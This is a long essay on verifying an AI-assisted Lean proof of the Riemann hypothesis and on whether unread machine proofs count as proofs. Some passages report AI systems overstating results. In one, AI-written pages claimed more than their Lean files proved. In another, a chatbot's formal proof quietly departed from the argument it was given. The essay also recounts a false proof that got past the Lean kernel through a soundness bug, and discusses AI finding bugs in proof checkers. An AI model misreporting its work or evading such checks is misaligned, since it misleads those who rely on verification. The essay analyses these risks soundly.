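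A complete Lean proof would take a few lines. The kernel and any other correct checker would accept it because the statement is true, but the statement isn't the twin prime conjecture, whatever it is called. The author could fix the statement by telling Lean to treat p and q as integers, for which 2 − 3 = −1.

Homza (2022) wrote on Lean's chat forum, in *confusing behavior of 'tauto'*, that one of Lean's automatic commands had proved a false statement. Within three minutes, two users replied that the statement was true, because in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0.

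Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude 0, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the author will eventually find out why. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof still goes through and the mistake can go unnoticed.

Reading the statement also gets harder when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium problems, that needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of its code are definitions that the statement depends on, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to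 have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thought the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, since an omission would make the theorem false, but it offers little protection against a definition that is too broad.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a rough idea of how common such mismatches are. The site, which is written by instances of an AI model, used Buzzard's questions to check the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but the site had to correct thirteen statements on its pages that claimed more than the files proved.

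The first question was unusually easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already had a formal statement of it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, the year before anyone had a proof. The statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

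The condition with n excludes the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It uses n + 1 instead of n because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The condition that s is not 1 is there because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, including at 1, where the true zeta function has none. The subtraction problem doesn't arise here, because these are complex numbers.

The definition of the zeta function itself still has to be checked. In the same project, Loeffler and Stoll also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which depends on the same theory of L-functions. They would probably have noticed if their definitions had been badly wrong. They also had no proof to fit the statement to when they wrote it, so there is no reason to suspect them of making it easier for Claude.

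### Whether the code compiles

A Lean proof that no one has compiled may refer to a theorem that does not exist or contain a step that does not work. Compiling the proof rules out these failures, but this requires a powerful computer for very large proofs. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory trying to compile it. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also runs AI-generated code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because the code could in theory delete his files.

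Lean can report no errors without having checked the proof if the build leaves out the file with the main theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for anyone who claims a result, warns authors to make sure that the build includes this file. The result of a check also depends on the version of Lean, because the language changes quickly. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files had stopped compiling under newer releases, although nothing was wrong with their mathematics.

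### Whether it proves that statement

Lean code can compile without proving the theorem. The author may have left a `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, somewhere in a million lines. Lean also lets authors add axioms, which it accepts without proof, so a dishonest author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Both problems show up in the list of axioms that Lean can print for a theorem.

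A legitimate proof normally depends on at most three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal, as they do when they count 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction. The third, a form of the axiom of choice, lets them pick an element from any nonempty collection without giving a rule for picking it. Most mathematicians use all three without thinking about it.

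Definitions can cause subtler problems. Lean's syntax is flexible enough that a file can redefine the natural numbers, or addition, and then prove a statement that looks exactly like a famous theorem. The Lean community's guidelines also warn about statements with names like `TheRiemannHypothesis` that are unrelated to the actual hypothesis. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as proofs written to deceive. This is harsh on most of them, but sensible when there is more code than anyone can inspect.

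The reference recommends a tool named comparator for such proofs. Someone first writes a short "challenge" file that contains the statement, imports only trusted definitions and has `sorry` in place of a proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly this statement, that every definition the statement depends on is the same, and that the proof uses no extra axioms. A reader can ignore everything else in the submission. Comparator doesn't check whether the challenge states the intended theorem, so my twin prime theorem would pass.

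A Lean proof also depends on Lean's axioms, which differ from the usual ones. Mathematicians usually take set theory as their foundation, while Lean uses type theory, which gives every object a type and so rules out certain paradoxes. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino (2026) proved that a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in ordinary set theory plus an assumption that infinitely many extremely large infinite sets exist. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this kind, about how far the count of primes strays from the estimate. A Lean proof of it might therefore rely on slightly more than the usual axioms, though this will worry few number theorists.

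### Whether the kernel is right

Everything described so far depends on the kernel, which failed in July 2026. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes the failure in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if one starts with any positive whole number and keeps halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, one always reaches 1. The code contained no `sorry`, but the kernel accepted it only because it exploited a bug that left part of a certain kind of definition unchecked. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which one can prove anything. The developers had a fix ready within an hour of his report.

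The standard protection is to check the proof again with a kernel that someone else wrote. Kumar's code had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel by Chris Bailey, because the week-old version he used had a different bug that let the code through. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, concluded that independent checkers add little. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared them to a spare car that is towed everywhere and then breaks down too.

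This seems too pessimistic. Bailey's project had already fixed the bug in nanoda, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the proof. An attacker now has to find a separate bug in every kernel, and the bugs all have to let the same false proof through. Still, Paulson was right that agreement between two programs is weaker evidence than it looks if an AI is good at finding bugs in both.

Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, responded by building con-leche, a kernel with a proof of its own reliability. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so the program cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This rules out errors caused by programming mistakes in the kernel. A bug in the software that compiles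 or runs con-leche could still cause errors, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into another programming language, Rust. The translation, con-ron, relies on a different compiler.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. Others are more worried. In September, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announced a wager that within a year an AI-generated proof of a significant result would pass comparator, survive at least 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean users, and then turn out to be flawed. The flaw could be in the statement or in Lean. The bet is still open, but the November proof is unlikely to be such a case, given how simple its statement is and how many kernels have accepted it.

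### The checks on the November proof

The best public record of the first day is a log by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which gives times for most of the checks. All 175,187 modules, the separate files that make up the proof, had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on 20 November. The main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Sutherland also found that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out tampering with the library's definitions.

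By about 18:17 Lean's own kernel had rechecked every module. Nanoda accepted the whole proof at 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it at 21:19, after just over three minutes on 64. Another independent kernel, lean4lean, finished at about 21:55. It had run out of steps on five modules and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest Lean release returned no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof, but the successful con-leche run used a newer version.

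When Sutherland last updated this log, at 22:05, neither the full comparator run nor the official kernel's check of the exported proof had finished. The export is a plain data file of about 62 gigabytes that lists every definition and step. Checking it is safer than checking the original Lean code, which can run programs while it compiles and might interfere with the result.

The Lean and Mathlib communities published their statement at 13:55 the next day, about 21 hours after Sutherland's copy finished compiling. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. Comparator and a separate tool in con-leche had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several kernels from outside the Lean team had accepted the export.

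Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks from the archive that Alpöge had published. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) reports that they finished without errors on 21 November. Five days later he also confirmed the 76,000-line version, which Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had produced with Claude and which is easier to study. It states the same five theorems in the same words and proves them with 794 modules instead of 175,187. Comparator and all six kernels that come with Lean accepted it after five hours. Rubinstein had to run comparator without its sandbox because his university's computers do not allow one, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

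Claude found much of the proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This reliance on Claude would be a weakness if their reports were the only evidence, but they published their logs and instructions for repeating the checks, and dozens of other people compiled the proof. Nanoda is also older than con-leche and does not depend on it. An error would have to go undetected in all of these checks, which is far less likely than a few referees missing a gap in a 200-page paper.

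### What the October certificates cover

OpenAI's October release had much less uniform evidence behind it. Buzzard estimated that around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code; Leech and colleagues counted 42% early on. A paper could include Lean code without a computer having checked its main theorem. Buzzard looked at 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main result. If the same proportion holds for all the papers with code, about 39% of the 722 have a formal version of the main theorem.

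One of the 38 is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960. The paper claims to prove the conjecture in full, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard finds even that impressive, and he points out that OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem. His impression is that the company released what it had while some formal proofs were incomplete.

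Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the first withdrawals came less than 24 hours after the release. The problem was a sign error in a crucial step, which is the kind of mistake that Lean's kernel catches, and none of the three papers had Lean code. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that formal checking helps, because more than half of the released papers had no Lean code, and three withdrawals from that group would not be surprising even if checking made no difference. The case for Lean depends on how it works, not on this example.

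To confirm that a formal statement matches the original problem, someone has to compare the Lean statement with the theorem in the paper, and then compare that theorem with the problem as mathematicians first posed it. OpenAI's repository includes challenge files for comparator, which make the first comparison easier by separating the statements from the proofs, but a person still has to read them. On 12 November, five weeks after the release, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet run his tests systematically on the October results. He had no reason to expect failures, but for many of these papers a Lean check established less than it would for the Riemann hypothesis eight days later.

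Even a perfect match between the statements does not show that the written proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a short argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the argument wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot returned a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the check succeeded even though the written argument was wrong.

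They found similar differences in OpenAI's September work on the Navier–Stokes equations. At one point the paper claims to control a solution using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that Lean has shown the theorem to be true without checking the text, so the text needs ordinary peer review. This matters for the October papers because other mathematicians will want to reuse their lemmas and methods as well as their main theorems. The problem does not arise for Alpöge's proof, because he published no written version.

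### Ideas and authorship

A kernel checks every step in the same way. When Rubinstein ran nanoda on the original proof, it checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems and found no errors. Some of them must contain the idea of using √X theta lifts, and many more must be routine facts about inequalities, but the result does not show which are which. It also does not explain why the zeros lie on the line or show whether a simpler argument exists. The Lean and Mathlib communities ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the new ideas. Mathematicians disagree about whether they should fully accept a proof before its ideas have been explained.

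The check also doesn't show who did the work. Every kernel would have given the same result if Alpöge had typed all 17 million lines himself, or if Claude had produced them without guidance. The communities' statement congratulates Alpöge and does not mention Claude or AI. It would be a mistake to read this as a judgment about credit, because the communities' tests could not have supported one.

Outsiders therefore have to rely on what the people involved say about how the proofs were produced. Even the length of the collaboration is unclear. Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks, while Torres, summarizing Quanta Magazine's coverage, refers to months of guided work. A Lean certificate also can't confirm OpenAI's statement that most of its October results came from a single prompt, because the certificate would look the same if a team of mathematicians had spent a year helping.

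## Whether a proof that no one understands is enough

The November checks left very little room to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they did not explain why. Kevin Buzzard made this point when he said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Buzzard, an advocate of Lean, was not questioning the certificate. As McBurnett quotes it, his remark begins "At the minute", so he presumably expects this to change.

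Other people denied that the code was a proof. The science journalist Elise Cutts wrote in *AI is turning math into a science* (2026) that this claim was common on social media after the release. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had made it a year before any such code existed. He told the video channel 3Blue1Brown that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count as a proof, and said, "I just don't care that that exists".

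### Knowing that and knowing why

The whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. One can prove this by checking that the formula holds for n = 1 and that it still holds whenever n goes up by 1, because n(n + 1)/2 plus the next number, n + 1, equals (n + 1)(n + 2)/2. A computer could confirm every step instantly, but a reader may still not know where the formula came from.

Another way is to write the numbers from 1 to n in a row, and the same numbers backwards underneath. Each column adds up to n + 1 and there are n columns, so two copies of the sum make n(n + 1). Someone who has seen this knows why the formula contains n + 1 and why it divides by 2. They can also add up 5 + 8 + 11 + … + 302 without a new proof. There are 100 numbers, and the first and last add up to 307, so the total is 100 × 307 / 2, or 15,350.

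Both proofs make the formula equally certain, but it is harder to define what the second one adds. Avigad (2026) notes in *Mathematical Understanding* that philosophers of mathematics have traditionally studied what justifies a claim to knowledge, although mathematicians ultimately want understanding. Several philosophers have recently tried to define understanding, and an essay in Boston Review jokes that no two of them agree. One account says that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it, while another says it means having the abilities that successful reasoning requires.

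One can at least test abilities. In the 1980s Stan Letovsky wrote a thesis on what it means to understand a computer program, in which he analyzed what programmers said aloud while maintaining software. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) hopes some of this carries over to mathematics, because proofs and programs are closely related. Maintenance seems a good test of understanding, since people can run a program they don't understand but will struggle to change it. Likewise, a mathematician who understands a proof can adapt it to a similar problem, say which assumptions matter, and repair it if someone finds a gap. In late November hardly anyone could have done this with the Riemann proof without asking Claude.

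### The argument that it is not a proof

Two philosophers, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, turned the complaint into an argument in December. They start from what sets mathematics apart from the sciences. Scientific evidence leaves room for disagreement, whereas a proof can pass certainty from one person to another. In outline, the argument is:

1. A proof must be shareable. Mathematicians have to be able to grasp its ideas, discuss them and pass them on.
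2. A proof must be intelligible, so that a mathematician could in principle check it alone, without taking anyone's word for it.
3. A proof must give people insight into why the theorem is true.
4. The Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis does none of this.
5. So the code is not a proof in the sense that matters.

Many mathematicians would answer that a formal proof is the gold standard. Proofs in journals leave gaps and contain small mistakes, but they are usually said to establish their theorems because someone could, in principle, expand them into complete formal proofs. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, the Stanford PhD student Stepan Nesterov (2026) quotes David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which a proof is a sequence of formal statements, and each statement is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "if A, then B". This definition does not require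 anyone to understand the proof. By Hilbert's standard, the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, even if it would be unpleasant to read.

De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI-written formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider that ideal. Their view has some support from Weatherall and Wolfson, who argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. A proof has epistemic value, in their sense, if it is well suited to the roles that proofs play, and should play, in mathematical practice.

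One famous incorrect proof had such value. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any flat map if neighboring regions must have different colors. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. Kempe's main idea was to follow a chain of regions that alternate between two colors and swap the colors along it. Heawood used these chains to prove that five colors are enough, and they were still important in the 1976 proof of the four-color theorem.

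But the same example is a problem for anyone who defines proof by its effect on readers. Kempe's argument wasn't a proof, even though it was shareable and intelligible and gave people a strong sense that they understood why the theorem was true. De Toffoli would presumably agree, since she coined the term "simil-proof" for an argument that has no obvious errors but may turn out to be wrong. A definition therefore has to include correctness as well as the three conditions above, and Lean is good at establishing correctness.

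On 20 November, Masullo's manuscript appeared alongside Alpöge's code, and mathematicians could choose which to study. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) contrasted a human proof attempt that had been holding up under months of review with "something inscrutable" from a company's private technology, and wrote, "I know what I'll be reading". IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, reported the next day that Vakil had said the problems readers had found in Masullo's draft would need to be resolved before anyone could accept it. Preferring the manuscript was reasonable, because there may be more to learn from a readable proof with gaps, but it was not a way to find out whether the hypothesis was true.

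The magazine's introduction to De Toffoli and Duede's essay calls their definition of proof "radical" and "new". This is slightly awkward, because much of their argument is historical. They say that proofs have generally been intelligible and shareable, and had to be to justify what mathematicians believed. If mathematicians have always used the word "proof" this way, the definition has to fit the proofs they already accept.

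### The four-color theorem and the finite simple groups

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-color theorem with a computer. They supposed that some map needed five colors and considered the smallest such map. They listed more than a thousand small arrangements of regions and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. Their computer then spent over a thousand hours checking that, for each arrangement, a four-coloring of some smaller map could be used to color any map containing the arrangement with four colors. The smallest map supposed to need five colors could therefore be colored with four, so no map needs five.

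Thomas Tymoczko responded in 1979 with "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance". He argued that earlier proofs had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read and check the whole proof, but nobody could do this with the computer's part of the four-color proof. He said that mathematicians who accepted the theorem had changed what they meant by a proof, though he did not tell them to reject it. Their confidence depended partly on evidence that a computer was reliable, so mathematics now included something like an experiment.

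Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied the next year that only the method of checking had changed. On his view, surveying a proof is how people find out whether it is correct, not part of what makes it a proof. Teller's view prevailed in practice, as mathematicians call the result a theorem, use it as one, and did not create a separate category for it in the decades that followed.

De Toffoli and Duede could accept the proof of the four-color theorem without changing their position much. People understand why a finite list of arrangements is enough and what the computer does with each one, and only the repetitive part is beyond them. For the Riemann proof, by contrast, Alpöge offered four pages of ideas but no outline that another number theorist could follow.

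The classification of finite simple groups raises a different problem, because people wrote nearly all of it. The proof runs to at least 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles, and few mathematicians, if any, have ever been able to survey all of it. The leaders of the project announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but the part about a type of group called quasithin was missing until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it in 2004, in 1,221 pages. For two decades, mathematicians used a theorem whose proof was incomplete, and most had to trust a small number of specialists about whether the gap mattered.

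If a proof is shareable only when one person can grasp the whole of it, the classification probably isn't shareable. If it is enough for mathematicians to grasp all the parts between them, the finished classification is shareable, but the Riemann proof, as it stood in November, was not. De Toffoli and Duede need this second, weaker requirement. It is sensible, and the Riemann proof's failure to meet it is something new.

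But it fits badly with their point about not having to take anyone's word, because someone who relies on the classification takes the word of dozens of people. When Thomas Hales submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture, 12 referees spent four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain. They could not check all the computer calculations, as Emily Riehl recounts in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, and the *Annals of Mathematics* published the paper anyway. Years ago, in a talk that the magazine Plus reported, Buzzard complained that only one or two people in the world understand some published proofs. He said that one has to belong to an in-crowd with access to the experts to know which results to believe.

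A Lean proof is better in this respect. Anyone with a large enough computer can check it, and they can read Lean's kernel or write their own. They still have to trust the hardware, but not Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude.

Duede has defended something close to this himself. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), which he wrote with Kevin Davey, argues that a computer can give people a priori knowledge, the kind that comes from reasoning instead of observation. This holds even if nobody understands how the machine found its proof and the proof is too complex for any person to check, as long as a separate program checks it and people understand how that program works. That is almost exactly what happened in November. The argument doesn't contradict the 2026 essay, since one can know that a theorem is true without having what the essay calls a proof. But it means the case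 against the Riemann code has to depend on insight and can't depend much on testimony.

### Whether understanding can come later

The first version of the Riemann proof was a poor guide to how hard the argument is to understand. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called his figure of 250,000 pages a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages. He had let the Lean code grow because he found big numbers funny, and he bet that most of it would turn out to be unnecessary.

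Cutts estimated that just reading the original 17 million lines would take more than 13 work-years. At the same speed, the 76,000-line version would take about 16 working days. A number theorist could consider reading the shorter version, though reading the code isn't the same as understanding it.

Long proofs have often become short. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to argue that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored him, and in 1824 Niels Henrik Abel needed only six pages. In 1905 Emanuel Lasker published a 98-page proof of a theorem in algebra that can now be proved in less than a page. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 proof of the resolution of singularities was 216 pages long, and a proof now takes between 10 and 20.

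These examples probably make the process look more reliable than it is, because people remember the proofs that shrank. Kurt Gödel showed that some statements have proofs but no reasonably short ones in a given formal system. Other theorems may have no explanation beyond a long search. In 2016 three computer scientists proved that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is colored red or blue, some three numbers of the same color will satisfy a² + b² = c². Their computer's proof took up 200 terabytes. The numbers up to 7,824 can be colored to avoid this, and there may be no reason for the difference beyond the result of the search. The Riemann hypothesis is a much more general statement with links to many areas of mathematics, so it would be surprising if there were no more to say about it.

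AI may also tend to use arguments that people find strange. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared the earlier results used in AI proofs with those used in the human proofs in Thomas Heath's English edition of Euclid. The two were more likely to differ when a proposition needed a more complex proof. This is only weak evidence that the Riemann proof will be hard to explain, because Euclid's geometry is very different from theta lifts and an unfamiliar proof can still be clear.

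Riehl expected people to respond to an incomprehensible AI proof by trying to prove the theorem themselves, and thought they might find a new proof that way. She also told the radio program Science Friday that if the AI's proof is in ordinary language, there is an argument for throwing it in the garbage and asking for a formal one. People can be certain that a proof in Lean is correct even if they can't follow it, which isn't true of a proof in prose. For example, in 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted more than 500 pages of work on the abc conjecture that most number theorists could not follow. Six years later Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix said they had found a serious gap, which Mochizuki denied.

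If people do come to understand the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede will have to say whether the code has become a proof. It would be strange if the same file were not a proof in 2026 and became one in 2028 without anyone changing it. They could say that the file never becomes a proof, and that the proof is whatever explanation people eventually write. This is consistent, but it means the theorem was certain for two years before it had a proof, which most mathematicians would find an uncomfortable way to talk. It seems simpler to call the code a proof that nobody had yet understood. Either way, understanding it takes the same work, which Terence Tao calls digestion.

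### Thurston and the value of a bare truth

In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994), William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, argued that the right question is how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, not how they prove theorems. He wrote that their goal is not to produce proofs to meet "some abstract production quota". He believed the controversy over the four-color theorem reflected people's desire to understand a proof as well as know the result, more than doubts about whether the theorem was true.

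Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. In the 1970s he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising each other not to enter it because Thurston was cleaning it out. He thought plenty of good questions remained. But he had written his results in a dense style that few outsiders could follow, and he had given people answers when they wanted a way of thinking. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put much more effort into teaching others how he saw the subject, and that field grew.

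This is one man's account of why his colleagues left, and other explanations are possible. Thurston's theorems were correct and important, and he was available to answer questions about them. If they still drove mathematicians out of a field, hundreds of harder-to-read AI results appearing on one day could drive mathematicians out of many fields.

Several writers in 2026 took up Thurston's position. Collas (2026) describes written proofs as the residue of mathematics and shared understanding as its product, and argues that AI is reducing the work of producing written proofs towards zero. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls that his best theorem came to him one morning in Lausanne before a conference talk. He had already quit academia, so he mentioned it in a remark at the bottom of his last slide and never wrote it up. By Thurston's standard, a theorem that only one person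 understands is not much better than a proof that nobody understands, because it does little to help other people think.

Writing formal proofs can help people think. The Mathlib maintainer Filippo Nuccio, in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), argues that mathematicians understand mathematics better by formalizing it, and that the result is a record of their understanding. This seems right about Mathlib, whose contributors have to decide on every definition. Claude did most of that work for the Riemann proof, so people missed the benefit.

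On the other side, Yates points out that the new proof confirms hundreds of results that had depended on the hypothesis. Nobody needs to understand theta lifts to use Schoenfeld's bound on the number of primes. Mathematicians regularly rely on theorems whose proofs they have never read. In May, Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* predicted that a proof would have "sweeping consequences across mathematics".

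It is less clear how much of this was new. Neuroskeptic (2026) notes in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* that people already assumed the hypothesis was true. The certificate mostly removed the little doubt that remained. Knowing only that a result is true is more useful when the result is unexpected. Most experts had guessed the wrong answer to Aaronson and Kuperberg's question about quantum computers, which OpenAI's model settled in October. Even an unreadable proof of the right answer would have stopped people from spending years on the wrong one.

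A certificate also covers only the statement it certifies. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved a conjecture of Emil Artin, assuming a version of the Riemann hypothesis for certain functions that are not Dirichlet L-functions. One case of the conjecture is that for infinitely many primes p, the decimal expansion of 1/p has the longest possible repeating block, with p − 1 digits. The prime 7 is an example, because 1/7 = 0.142857 142857.... Alpöge's theorem is not strong enough for Hooley's argument. Alpöge expects his method to extend to the other functions, but someone has to know how the method works to find out. Even people who only want more theorems therefore have a practical reason to care why a theorem is true.

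In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, argues that the aim of mathematics is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries, rather than to let people slowly develop their personal intuition. He is right to want both knowledge and understanding. The November proof added a little to knowledge immediately, but almost nothing to understanding until people could explain it.

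### An oracle, a short proof and a long one

Suppose a machine had answered thousands of mathematical questions without a mistake and then, when asked about the Riemann hypothesis, printed the word "true". Tymoczko imagined a similar case, in which Martians trust a brilliant mathematician named Simon so completely that they start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers.

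Nobody in this dispute would call an oracle's answer a proof. It offers neither the sequence of statements that Hilbert requires nor anything to understand, which Thurston, De Toffoli and Duede require. Some hold that a certified truth is progress because other theorems depend on it, but a sufficiently reliable oracle would support the same theorems. To treat the two cases differently, they have to distinguish trusting a machine's track record from checking its work. Cutts compares mathematicians before AI to a telescope and an astronomer in one. In those terms, mathematicians with an oracle would be astronomers who can't open the telescope, whereas Lean at least lets them inspect the part that matters.

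The machine's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a short, shareable proof that anyone who knows some algebra can check without trusting anybody. But someone could do all the algebra and still have no idea why such a map exists, or why it took 87 years to find one. If a proof must give insight, the counterexample may not be a proof, which is very hard to believe. If insight isn't required, De Toffoli and Duede lose the condition they relied on most in arguing against the Riemann code. The remaining difference is that the counterexample is short enough for a person to follow every step, and the Riemann code is not.

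Thurston's view works better here because it does not specify which arguments count as proofs. On his view, a counterexample that nobody learns from is a small contribution, and it becomes a larger one if people find out where it came from. The drawback is that there is no sharp line, so someone has to judge how much people have learned, and experts will disagree.

A checked proof that is too long to read still counts as a proof under Hilbert's definition, whether it runs to 76,000 lines, 17 million lines or 200 terabytes. If De Toffoli and Duede rejected proofs for their length, they would have to reject the classification of the finite simple groups, and if they rejected proofs for using a computer, they would have to reject the four-color theorem. Their best option is to ask whether people can together explain how the argument works and why the parts they leave to a machine are routine.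 Appel and Haken could do this in 1976, and so could the people behind the 200-terabyte proof, but nobody could do it for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute seems to want something similar before it pays its prize, since it holds that formal verification alone is not enough, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026).

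## How a machine's proof becomes an explanation

OpenAI posted its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October, and by 19 October number theorists had worked out which ideas it used. The November proof is harder. Ten days after Alpöge released it, several people had shortened, mapped and summarized it, mostly with AI, but no one had explained all of it. Computers had checked both proofs, so correctness doesn't explain the difference.

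### The idea of the quasi-Riemann proof

The proof uses the Möbius function, μ(n), which is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise, it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if n has an odd number, so μ(6) = 1, μ(7) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. The signs look like coin flips. The positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so the sum of μ(n) for every n up to a million is only 212.

These totals matter because 1/ζ(s) is the sum of μ(n)/nˢ over all n, and a zero of ζ would make 1/ζ infinite. If the total up to X never exceeds roughly X to the power 7/8, the sum is finite for every s with real part above 7/8, so ζ has no zeros there. To prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, it is therefore enough to show that the cancellation saves some fixed power of X. Nobody knew how to show this from the signs alone.

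The idea is easiest to see in a later version, Ji's *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (2026), which set out to give a shorter, more readable proof. Ji had the idea for this version, and a GPT model wrote the first proof. Ji works with the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. They have their own primes, Möbius function and zeta function, and this zeta function equals ζ(s) times a Dirichlet L-function. The L-function is finite everywhere, so it cannot cancel a zero of ζ. Therefore, if the product has no zeros in some region, neither does ζ.

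Take a Gaussian prime c other than the smallest one, 1 + i. Every number x that c does not divide has one of four labels: 1, i, −1 or −i. The label is 1 exactly when x leaves the same remainder as some fourth power on division by c. If c is a product of primes, one multiplies the labels. To form the Gauss sum g(c), one multiplies the label of each remainder x by the value of a certain wave at x, and adds up the results. When c has no repeated prime factor, g(c) has the same size as c, so only its direction in the complex plane is in doubt. Ji's first lemma gives the square of that direction:

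g(c)² / |c|² = μ(c) × (c / |c|) × (the label of −1)

Here |c| is the size of c, and c/|c| is its direction. One has to choose correctly among c, −c, ic and −ic. The first factor is the unpredictable sign, and the last two are easy to compute. For example, 3 is still prime among the Gaussian integers, and the correct choice is −3. Its Gauss sum is 3 or −3, so the left side is 1. On the right, μ is −1, the direction of −3 is −1, and the label of −1 is 1, so the product is also 1.

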